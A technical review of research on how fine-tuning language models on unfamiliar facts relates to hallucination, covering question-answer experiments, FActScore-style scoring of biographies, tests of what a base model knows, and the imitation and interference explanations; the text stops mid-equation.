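# Unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and hallucination in long-form biography generation

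## The question, and the short-answer finding behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Researchers call this hallucination. One suspected cause is that developers prepare the models for use by training them to imitate good answers, some of which contain facts the models never learned. Experiments with short factual questions support this. A model that has memorised enough unfamiliar answers starts to get other questions wrong, including ones it used to get right. It is a separate question whether the same training also makes biographies worse, because a biography contains dozens of claims and can get worse in ways that a one-word answer cannot.

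### Pretraining, fine-tuning and what a model knows

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of books, articles and web pages from the words before it. Its parameters come to encode many facts, because a fact such as Paris being in France helps to predict sentences about Paris. The resulting base model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do both through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce the answers in a much smaller set of prompt-answer pairs.

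Each of those answers shows the model how to respond (when to answer, how much detail to give, how confident to sound) and also trains it to state particular facts, as Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stick to What You Know*. Suppose an answer gives the birthplace of a minor painter who barely appears in the pretraining text. Training pushes the model towards the correct town, but the model may learn either that fact or a tendency to confidently name some town whenever a prompt asks about a painter. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call such examples unfamiliar because they involve concepts outside the base model's knowledge. By 2023 several researchers, including John Schulman, had conjectured that these examples teach a model to make things up.

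Testing the conjecture requires determining what a model knows. This can't simply be read off its parameters, so researchers usually ask the model questions. But its answers can vary with the wording of the question, the sample questions placed before it and the randomness in how the model picks words, so knowledge measured this way is a matter of degree. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses of knowledge. A model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and "knows" the fact if it answers correctly across different phrasings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. *Inside-Out* (2025) instead defines knowledge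 by how the model ranks the right answer against all the plausible wrong ones. So "unknown" in a fine-tuning study means unknown by that study's test, and the model may still contain some of the facts that fail it.

### The experiment with question–answer pairs

Nearly all later work builds on a controlled experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions built from database entries, such as where a place is, who founded a company, or whom a person married. They gave each question to the base model, Google's mid-sized PaLM 2-S, after each of ten different sets of four sample questions. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They then used these answers to sort every question into one of four categories.

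| Category | Base model's answers | Example question and correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most likely answer is right every time | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | The most likely answer is right some of the time | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | The most likely answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist |
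| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County |

About 36% of the collection fell into the Unknown category. Gekhman and colleagues built training sets that each had 6,142 question–answer pairs and the same mix of 12 question types, and varied only the share of Unknown pairs. They trained for 50 passes through the data, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. They compared this fully trained model with the model at an early stop, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes.

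The model learned the Unknown pairs far more slowly than the rest. At the early stop it had fitted most of the Known pairs but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown pairs from the training set barely changed accuracy at that point. Accuracy fell later, as the model memorised them. With a half-Unknown training set, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. With an all-Unknown set, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. The all-Unknown set also reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model had answered correctly every time and none of which appeared in training.

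A simple regression over all the runs summarises the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*

Here *k* is the number of Known pairs the model has fitted, as a share of the whole training set, and *u* is the same share for Unknown pairs. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation. It is only a rough guide at the extremes, predicting 28.6% for a fully memorised all-Unknown set against the 25.8% observed, but the signs of its coefficients are clear. Memorising where unfamiliar places are also made the model worse at answering who founded a company, a type of question absent from training. Accuracy on such untrained types fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained types.

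Early stopping may be an easy remedy for a single task, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that it could work less well when the training data mixes many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. Developers usually fine-tune general assistants on such mixtures. Gekhman and colleagues also found that less well-known facts can make better training data than the best-known ones. Models trained only on MaybeKnown pairs scored 43.6% with early stopping, against 40.5% for models trained only on HighlyKnown pairs.

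They also tried replacing the answer to every Unknown training question with "I don't know". In the half-Unknown set, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and accuracy stayed at that level through all 50 passes. The error rate improved because the model refused more questions. At the early stop it answered only 58.7% of questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, fewer than the model that always answered.

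Other short-answer studies found a similar pattern. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 2,500 known facts, 2,500 unknown ones or a mixture. The known facts gave the best accuracy and the unknown ones the worst. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people who each had a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. When every training example for one of these attributes was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for people it already knew fell by more than half. A small number of unknown examples did more harm when the training data included no known examples of the same attribute. Their dataset has "Biography" in its name, but it consists of short questions about people. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why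 Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the pattern on two newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and traced it mainly to interference between similar names.

The timing is less settled. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on new individuals made performance on the pretraining facts collapse within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about them. Mixing in old examples only partly helped. If this timing is more typical, stopping early protects less than the PaLM experiment suggests.

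### True facts that the model holds weakly

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers worse even when the model has already seen the facts in pretraining. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, pretrained a small model on made-up facts, some frequent and some rare, and then fine-tuned it only on facts from that pretraining data. Fine-tuning on the rare facts gave clearly worse answers than fine-tuning on the frequent ones.

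They then ran a comparison on real data. From PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, they took questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor" and split them by the popularity of the subject. For example, one training set included a question about which country Chrysler is in, and the other included the same question about an obscure place called Robinson. Both sets taught the same three answers, and the test used only questions with other answers. The model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5% and the one trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4%, while the model without fine-tuning scored 20.1%. Training on obscure subjects therefore helped, but less than training on popular ones. On broader question sets, the more popular half of the data beat the less popular half by 4 to 7%. The gap was smallest on the most famous test subjects and widened as less famous ones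 were added, so training a model on obscure facts was a poor way to improve its answers about obscure subjects.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a shortcut. A model can answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" from what it has stored about Edwin Wallock, or it can attend to the word "occupation" and answer "actor". They prove that in a single-layer transformer, the choice depends on how strongly the model has stored the fact, which they call salience. The answer is wrong when attention to the name falls below a constant divided by the salience, so weakly stored facts fail first. A training step on a low-salience fact tends to move attention from the name to the wording of the question, and it does so for every name that appears with the same wording. Steps on high-salience facts have the opposite effect. Consistent with this, they found that Llama-7B attended more to the subject's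 name when fine-tuned on popular subjects. The proof is only suggestive for real models, which have many layers, but it shows how true training data can suppress knowledge that remains in the parameters.

### From one answer to a whole biography

Gekhman and colleagues say their conclusions still need testing on long answers. The first reason is that a reply to a short question is right, wrong or a refusal, while a biography can leave out the birth date, say "studied in Germany" instead of naming a university, stop after three sentences, or mix two false claims with eight true ones. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of the same training data. Even if two models know the same amount, one trained on answers full of details it may not know writes detailed answers with errors, while one trained on answers that omit those details writes shorter answers with fewer errors.

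Even for a single fact, a model's short answer doesn't reliably predict whether its long answer will be correct. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for the same facts twice, once in isolation and once as part of a request for five related facts. The two replies were both right or both wrong in only 73–78% of cases, and where they differed, the short answer was usually the correct one. Within the longer request, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth, and one error made another more likely. A biography prompt specifies even less, since it lets the model choose which facts to mention.

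The other reason is that the two kinds of study count different things as errors. Gekhman and colleagues define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the base model could answer. Their test could hardly detect anything else, because the models scored at most 3.2% on Unknown test questions, whatever the training, and so had almost no room to do worse. Biography studies count every false claim, including those about things the model never knew, and the people in their tests are often obscure. A model could keep all its old knowledge and still do worse on such a test by inventing more.

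Failing to recall a known fact is different from inventing an unknown one, and some evidence suggests that the two failures also differ inside the model. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers by whether the model could give the right one under a direct prompt, then adjusted the model's internal activations to encourage correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors where the knowledge was present and under 8% where it was absent. But Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models encode little-known facts almost as often as popular ones and recall them far less often, so some apparent inventions about an obscure person may be failed recall.

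In an invented example, a model receives many requests for a biography of Ilse Varnhagen, a chemist with two minor papers and a short obituary. It refuses half of them and makes ten atomic claims (short statements with one checkable fact each) in each of the rest. 40% of these claims are false, so the average is two false claims per request. After fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples, the average rises to three. The increase could come from fewer refusals, more claims per biography, or a larger share of false claims.

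| | Requests answered | Claims per biography | Share of claims false | False claims per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 10 | 40% | 2 |
| Higher error rate | 50% | 10 | 60% | 3 |
| More claims | 50% | 15 | 40% | 3 |
| Fewer refusals | 75% | 10 | 40% | 3 |

People who ask about Varnhagen receive the same number of falsehoods in each of the last three rows, but only one row has a higher error rate. A single score such as FActScore, the usual measure for biographies, does not distinguish the three. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which aims to extend the short-answer finding to long texts, therefore reports the share of supported claims, the number of claims and the refusal rate separately. Its pilot runs had shown that length by itself affects accuracy. The short-answer experiments are most directly relevant to the error rate, mainly on facts the model previously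 got right. They do not establish whether unfamiliar training examples change the share of false claims, the number of claims or the refusal rate for someone like Varnhagen, about whom the base model has almost no information.

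## How fabrication and unfamiliarity are measured

Studies of unfamiliar training examples need to determine how many false claims a model's biographies contain and which claims in the training data the base model had not already learned. Researchers usually use other language models for both tasks, because checking by hand is slow and expensive.

### Scoring one biography

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most of these studies use or adapt. A case from Becker and colleagues illustrates its three steps. They asked a small Qwen model, fine-tuned on ordinary human-written answers, for a biography of Maja Jager, a Danish archer born in December 1991. The model instead described a Swedish singer born in March 1989 who won a television talent contest, came tenth at Eurovision and worked with the Red Cross.

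First, a language model goes through the biography sentence by sentence and lists each fact as a separate atomic claim. The opening sentence about Jager would give about five: that she is Swedish, is a singer, is a songwriter, was born on 17 March 1989, and was born in Stockholm. Min and colleagues used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, for this step. Human annotators who revised its lists split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the number of claims in a biography depends partly on who or what does the splitting.

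In the second step, retrieval, a search program picks the five passages from the person's Wikipedia page that best match each claim. In the third step, verification, a language model reads the claim and its passages and decides whether the claim is true. Jager's page opens by describing her as a Danish archer and giving her real birth date, which contradicts most of the invented biography. Becker and colleagues' checker marked 1 of the biography's 22 claims true and 21 false. The biography's precision is therefore 1/22, or 4.5%, and its error rate is 95.5%.

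The FActScore of a model is the average precision of its answers:

FActScore = average, over answered prompts, of (supported claims ÷ all claims)

Human annotators can also mark a claim as irrelevant. One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia listed three television programmes she had supposedly appeared in, and it was split into eight claims. The annotators found support for four, but not for the two saying that she had appeared in the second and third programmes. They marked the other two, which said that those programmes are television shows, as irrelevant because this hardly matters if she was not in them. Irrelevant claims still count towards the total, so the sentence scores 4/8 rather than 4/6.

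### The people and things that models describe

The two most common test sets are Bios and WildHalu. Bios goes back to Min and colleagues, who chose people with Wikipedia pages evenly from five levels of fame and four regions of the world. ChatGPT's precision was about 80% for the most famous people and 16% for the least famous, so an overall score depends heavily on the mix of fame levels. Becker and colleagues use 500 people and take each person's Wikipedia page as the only evidence. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also has a test set called Bios, but it contains 932 different people.

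WildHalu tests what a model knows about varied subjects, including places, products and software. Becker and colleagues say that about half of these subjects lack Wikipedia pages, but in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe all 7,000 as absent from Wikipedia. Both studies use a sample of 500 subjects, and Becker and colleagues check the answers against Google search results. Scores on Bios and WildHalu are not directly comparable because the subjects and the evidence used to check answers differ.

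### Agreement with human judges

Min and colleagues had two freelance fact-checkers label the same claims in a tenth of their biographies. The two agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. Most disagreements were over claims open to interpretation, such as whether Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, counts as a producer.

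For each of these three chatbots, the best automatic checker came within two points of the human score, but no single checker did so for all three. ChatGPT, used as a checker, scored the precision of its own biographies at 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from human judges. A checker built on LLaMA, an open model from Meta, was within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Both checkers ranked the three chatbots correctly, and their scores correlated at 0.99 across a wider set of 12 models and human-written biographies. FActScore is therefore better at ranking models than at measuring what share of a biography is true. Even between two versions of one model, a difference of only a few points may be unreliable, because fine-tuning can change the style of the text and therefore the checker's bias.

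A checker can also get the total right while misjudging individual claims, because its errors cancel out. The LLaMA-based checker came closest to the human total for ChatGPT's biographies, but the ChatGPT-based one was better at identifying which claims were unsupported. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsupported claims a checker catches with how often the claims it flags are actually unsupported, was 80.2, compared with 70.5 for the LLaMA-based checker. Accuracy on individual claims matters for studies that use these verdicts to choose or rewrite training data.

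### Missing evidence, trivial claims and length

Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by the ChatGPT-based checker, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. For example, a checker may have to read a whole page to establish that an actor never appeared in a film. Without direct evidence, it may guess. Several checkers accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, probably because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

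Wikipedia also has gaps. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support. Three were true, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. The sample is small, but it suggests that measured error rates are somewhat too high for obscure people, about whom models also invent the most.

A model can instead raise its score by adding safe, uninformative claims, because FActScore gives every claim equal weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), on an open-source version of the method, lists this among its basic assumptions. Two of the four supported claims in the sentence about Garcia concern only a programme called *ASAP*: that it is a television show, and what its initials stand for. Becker and colleagues report that their checker accepts generic claims, such as that a singer has released several albums, even when the singer is fictitious.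 They also describe a model that gave the Pokémon character Glaceon the wrong type and the wrong evolution. The checker marked 15 of the model's claims true, 4 false and 4 not known. Becker and colleagues judged the description largely fabricated, yet it scores 79% under their rules.

Length also affects the score. Later claims were less often correct than earlier ones for all three chatbots that Min and colleagues tested, and also when ul Islam and colleagues asked for five related facts. One reason is that one error tends to lead to another. Min and colleagues also point out that biographies usually open with widely repeated facts such as nationality and profession. A model may therefore have a higher error rate merely because it has learned to write longer biographies.

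*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* controls for length in the training data. Its four main ways of building a training biography produce different numbers of claims, so for each person it cuts the longer versions to the same number of claims as the shortest. The trained models can still write biographies of different lengths.

### From a score to a number of false claims

Suppose a model receives *N* prompts and answers *A* of them. Its answers contain *C* claims in total, of which *F* are false. The number of false claims per prompt is *F*/*N*, which can be written as a product:

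*F*/*N* = (*A*/*N*) × (*C*/*A*) × (*F*/*C*)

In words:

false claims per prompt = share of prompts answered × claim density × error rate

The equation is exact because *A* and *C* cancel. FActScore concerns only the last factor. In Min and colleagues' tests, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, each scored about 40% but made very different numbers of false claims.

| | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Error rate | False claims per prompt | True claims per prompt |
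|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 100% | 17.4 | 60% | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91% | 45.6 | 60% | 24.9 | 16.6 |

Vicuna produces more than twice as many false claims per request as Alpaca, and also more than twice as many true ones. Vicuna's training data came from conversations with ChatGPT, while Alpaca's came from InstructGPT. ChatGPT's biographies are longer, averaging 37 claims to InstructGPT's 28. This fits the idea that fine-tuned models copy the level of detail in their training answers, although the two training sets also differ in other ways.

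There is one complication. The equation uses the error rate across all claims pooled together, whereas Min and colleagues' formula averages the precision of individual biographies, so that a short biography counts as much as a long one. Suppose one biography has 10 claims, 1 of them false, and another has 40 claims, 20 of them false. Their precisions are 90% and 50%, for an average of 70%, but only 29 of the 50 claims, or 58%, are true. Multiplying the average length (25 claims) by the average error rate (30%) gives 7.5 false claims per biography, when the real figure is 10.5. The difference is the covariance between length and error rate, a measure of how far the two rise together:

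false claims per answer = average length × average error rate + covariance of length and error rate

Calculating the number of false claims from a model's FActScore will give too low a figure if the model's longer biographies are also less accurate. *OpenFActScore* describes a model's score as the share of supported claims among all claims pooled across its biographies, which avoids this problem.

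### Different rules for the same answers

Studies also disagree about what to do with refusals. Min and colleagues leave them out of the score. Becker and colleagues count each refusal as a fully supported answer. One could also give refusals no credit at all, on the grounds that the user learned nothing. Min and colleagues' human-checked results show how much the choice matters:

| | Prompts refused | Score, refusals left out | Score, refusals count as 100% | Score, refusals count as 0% |
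|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 58.3 | 64.2 | 50.0 |
| PerplexityAI | 9.3% | 71.5 | 74.2 | 64.9 |

ChatGPT's score varies by 14 points across scoring rules, even though its answers are the same. The gap is larger for models that refuse more often. In Becker and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Instruct refused 243 of the 500 Bios prompts. The checker found support for 60.5% of the claims in its answers, but its FActScore was 79.3% under their rule, which would give 100% to a model that refused everything. Becker and colleagues also publish the number of refusals and the pooled share of supported claims, so readers can separate the effect of refusals from the accuracy of the answers.

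Measures also differ in how they treat claims without evidence. Min and colleagues count them as unsupported, while Becker and colleagues drop any claim that their checker marks "not known". In one answer about the Brandenburg Gate, the checker marked 7 claims true, 6 false and 2 "not known". The answer's precision is 7/15 (47%) if those 2 claims count as unsupported and 7/13 (54%) if they are dropped. Dropping such claims avoids penalising a model for gaps in the source, but it also leaves out fabrications that are too obscure to refute.

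The checker's instructions also affect the score. Wu and colleagues tell it to consider both the retrieved text and its own "latest knowledge", and Becker and colleagues follow their implementation. This may compensate for poor retrieval, but the checker may also approve a claim based on its own knowledge, which could be wrong, so the score no longer depends on the retrieved text alone.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) removed a penalty for short answers from FActScore. They describe the original metric as penalizing answers with fewer than ten atomic claims, although Min and colleagues' published formula has no such term. The penalty discourages a model from getting a perfect score with two or three safe statements, but it makes a measure of precision depend partly on the number of claims. Lin and colleagues instead report the average numbers of correct and false claims alongside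 the score. Before fine-tuning, for example, Llama 2 7B averaged 14.4 correct and 22.0 false claims per biography, or 36.4 in total, for a pooled error rate of 60%. Their main results do not include refusal rates, however, so a drop in the number of claims could come from shorter answers or from more refusals.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports precision, claim density and refusals separately, so readers can estimate false claims per prompt, though without the covariance term. The study uses a crude test for refusals, which looks for a first-person pronoun in the opening sentence. This catches "I'm sorry, I don't know much about her", but it would also catch "I believe she is a Danish archer". A manual check supported the test for the answers in the study, but the test might work less well for models that hedge in the first person.

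### Testing what the base model already knows

A training claim can be true but unfamiliar to the base model. For example, one of the human-written answers that Becker and colleagues tested correctly states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, but Qwen's base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, in all ten of its answers. A false claim can also be familiar, if the base model has the same misconception.

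Suppose a training biography correctly calls Maja Jager a Danish archer, and researchers want to know whether a base model already knows this. The simplest approach is to go by the biography's source. Lin and colleagues compare biographies that a model writes from memory with ones it writes using retrieved documents, and they take the second kind to contain more unfamiliar information. This is probably right on average, but it doesn't show whether the model knew a particular claim. A biography written from documents also contains many facts the model already knew. One written from memory may contain inventions, which Becker and colleagues give as a reason not to treat a model's own output as a record of its knowledge.

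Kang and colleagues measure how unfamiliar the whole prompt is. They show the base model a few sample biographies, have it write two about the person in the prompt, and use FActScore to count the false claims. The unfamiliarity score is the average count across the two biographies. They score plot summaries the same way. *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* scored 0, the film *The Whales of August* scored 3, and the early puppet series *Sam and Friends* scored 6. In both sets of experiments, they use the score to sort test prompts by difficulty.

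This score is a count, not a percentage, so it partly measures length. Four mistakes in a long biography make a well-known person look less familiar than an obscure person whose biography is two sentences, both wrong. The score also depends heavily on chance because it uses only two samples, and any error by the FActScore checker affects it. If the test were applied to training data, it would also miss differences within a biography. A base model might have learned Jager's sport and nationality but not her birth date, and all three claims would receive the same label. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account best fits completely unfamiliar prompts, while many real prompts are partly familiar.

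Wu and colleagues test individual claims through the probabilities that the base model assigns to words. Their measure, claim-conditioned probability, comes from earlier work on detecting false statements. At each token (a word or part of a word) in a claim, they list the most likely alternatives according to the model. A second model judges whether each alternative would keep the meaning, contradict it or do neither. The model's confidence at that token is then:

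confidence = probability of alternatives that keep the meaning ÷ probability of those that keep or contradict it

Multiplying the confidences of all the tokens in a claim and subtracting the result from 1 gives its uncertainty. In an invented example, the model gives "Danish" a probability of 0.2 and "Swedish" 0.5, so its confidence in the nationality is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. If it gives "archer" 0.1 and "singer" 0.3, its confidence in the profession is 0.25. The product is 0.07, and the uncertainty of the claim is 0.93. Ignoring alternatives that neither keep nor contradict the meaning prevents a choice between unrelated continuations from looking like ignorance. (Becker and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, with high values for known claims.)

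Wu and colleagues classify a claim as uncertain if its uncertainty value is above the 75th percentile for the training set, so about a quarter of the claims in any training set will count as uncertain, however well known the facts are. Becker and colleagues note that the measure is also sensitive to a claim's phrasing and position. Because every factor in the product is at most 1, adding words can never lower the uncertainty, which puts long claims at a disadvantage. A claim can also look familiar because the earlier part of the answer makes it predictable. After a statement that Jager competes for Denmark, a model can predict "Danish" without any other information about her. The measure is also a weak guide to truth. The best cut-off Wu and colleagues found for separating true from false claims in their models' answers was only about 62% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

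*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a claim is true from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. The model processes one claim at a time, and the probe uses the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer. An automatic checker provides the training labels by comparing claims with a reference document. For the biographies, these labels cover 250 people who appear in neither the fine-tuning data nor the test.

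A probe can respond to knowledge that the model would fail to produce in an answer, which a question-based test would miss. But the probe learns to predict the checker's verdicts, including the wrong ones, and it might succeed partly by learning which kinds of claims are usually true. The probe for Llama 2 Chat failed outright and rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, although the model presumably knew some of them. The three models in the study were also already chatbots, so the probes measure what a model knows after fine-tuning, not what its base model knew.

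Becker and colleagues ask the base model directly. For each claim that depends on knowledge, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. For Jager, they might include "Which sport does Maja Jager compete in?" and "Which Danish archer was born on 22 December 1991?" The stronger model then judges whether each of the ten answers states the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if it meets two conditions:

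- at least two of the five questions receive at least one answer that states the claim
- at most two of the five questions receive any answer that contradicts it

The first condition guards against questions that give the answer away, and the second allows for vague questions with several correct answers. In about 3,500 human-written answers to varied requests, this test classified 20.6% of the knowledge-dependent claims as unknown to Qwen 3 4B and 19.3% as unknown to OLMo 3 7B.

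The model probably knew some of these claims. One stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The rest of the training answer already named Warsaw as the capital, so only the year was new, but all five questions asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year. Three of them named the wrong city, each in reply to a different question, and the claim failed. A nearly identical claim passed with four supporting answers and six unrelated ones.

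Because the rule counts questions rather than answers, a claim can fail with more supporting answers and fewer contradicting ones than a claim that passes. The Warsaw claim failed with seven supporting answers and three contradicting ones, while a claim with two supporting and four contradicting answers can pass if the contradictions come from only two questions. Among the 8,199 claims classified as unknown to Qwen, 392 had at least six supporting answers. Another 1,575 had no contradicting answers, often because the judge was strict. For example, it treated answers about "language models" as unrelated to a claim about "large language models".

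If a test mislabels claims at random, the familiar and unfamiliar training sets become more alike, and the measured effect of unfamiliar claims tends to be too small. Systematic mistakes are harder to interpret. If a test tends to label long or detailed claims as unfamiliar, removing those claims also makes the training answers simpler. The model may then write shorter biographies with fewer errors just because the training answers were simpler.

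## Two theories of how unfamiliar examples change a biography

Researchers have two main explanations for the errors that follow fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues propose imitation, in which the model learns from these examples what kind of answer to give when it lacks the facts, and then gives that kind of answer about other unfamiliar subjects. Kaplan and colleagues propose interference, in which memorising new facts damages the model's knowledge of similar facts. The evidence for both comes mostly from short answers. In biographies, imitation should cause errors mainly about obscure people, while interference should cause errors about well-known ones.

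### Imitation: a default answer for unfamiliar prompts

When a training question is familiar, the base model already associates the subject with the answer, and fine-tuning can build on that association. When it is unfamiliar, there is little to build on. The model can still improve by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as:

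*P*<sub>unf</sub>(*y*) = arg min<sub>*P*(*y*)</sub> Σ *L*(*P*(*y*), *s<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *P*(*y*) gives each possible answer a probability that doesn't depend on the question, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the training answer to unfamiliar example *i*. The loss *L* is a penalty that grows as *P* gives that answer less probability. The blind guess is the *P* that makes the sum of these losses over only the unfamiliar examples smallest.

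Suppose ten training questions ask for the professions of people the model has never encountered. The answer is "actor" five times, "politician" three times and "painter" twice. In SFT, the loss on each answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Giving each profession a probability of one third results in an average loss of 1.10, while putting 90% on "actor" and 5% on each of the others results in 1.55. The lowest possible average loss, 1.03, comes from matching the training frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%. A model that has learned these frequencies will answer "actor" half the time when asked about another unfamiliar person. If the developers replace all ten answers with "I don't know", the model's guess for an unfamiliar person becomes "I don't know" with a probability of 100%.

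For this to work, the model must have an internal way to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes a possible mechanism. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, and found components that track whether the model recognises an athlete or film. Adjusting these components could make a model refuse questions about subjects it knew, or invent details about subjects it would otherwise decline to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model but also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that fine-tuning taught the model to use an existing signal to decide when to refuse.

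### Tests with exam and trivia questions

Kang and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 7B. One set of experiments used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%, and they used unfamiliar questions for half of the training examples. In one training set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

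Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C. Kang and colleagues plotted the results separately for each correct letter, so the drift towards B and C can't be due to those letters being correct more often in the test set.

The other experiments used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The base model answered each question 12 times, and a question counted as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. Kang and colleagues then trained three models on different versions of the answers:

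| Training answers | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | No such increase in "I don't know" |

The random version controls for the possibility that the model merely learned how often to answer "I don't know". If it had, the last two models would have behaved alike. Instead, only the model that had learned to give this answer to unfamiliar questions used it selectively.

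These experiments are good evidence for imitation in short answers, where researchers can list the possible outputs and compare their probabilities with the blind guess. They do not show that a model will copy the length, level of detail or tone of an unfamiliar biography. The test questions also resembled the training questions, whereas a general assistant learns from many kinds of request.

Models can also invent facts confidently before any fine-tuning. *How do language models learn facts?* trained a small model on biographies of made-up people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and measured the probability the model gave each correct value at the point where it appeared in a biography. For a person the model has not seen in training, the best strategy is to give each birthplace a probability equal to its overall frequency. The model instead put too much probability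 on particular wrong values, although it was less confident than about people it had learned. This overconfidence began as soon as the model started to learn facts about individuals. Unfamiliar fine-tuning examples may therefore shape a model's inventions without being their original cause.

### Interference: new facts disturb similar old ones

Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown question–answer pairs, then tested it only on other questions of the same types that the base model could already answer. Accuracy reached 93% within the first two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it memorised the unknown pairs. A model trained on the known pairs alone finished at 96%.

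They considered three explanations. Training might teach the model to answer regardless of what it knows, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might disturb old ones with similar internal representations. To compare these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name.

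With a million invented places, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points when the places had name-like labels and by about 4 when they had random identifiers. If the main cause were the number of new facts or the habit of answering unknown questions, the random identifiers should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Changing the countries to invented names or random codes made little difference.

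In a further test, Kaplan and colleagues varied the similarity by degrees. They replaced one or two tokens in each name-like label with pieces of random identifiers, and measured how close each kind of label was to real cities in the base model's last layer. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Labels of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
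|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain the pattern, they model factual memory as a single matrix that links a vector for each name, *k*, to a vector for each answer, *u*. Training on a new name with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old name by approximately:

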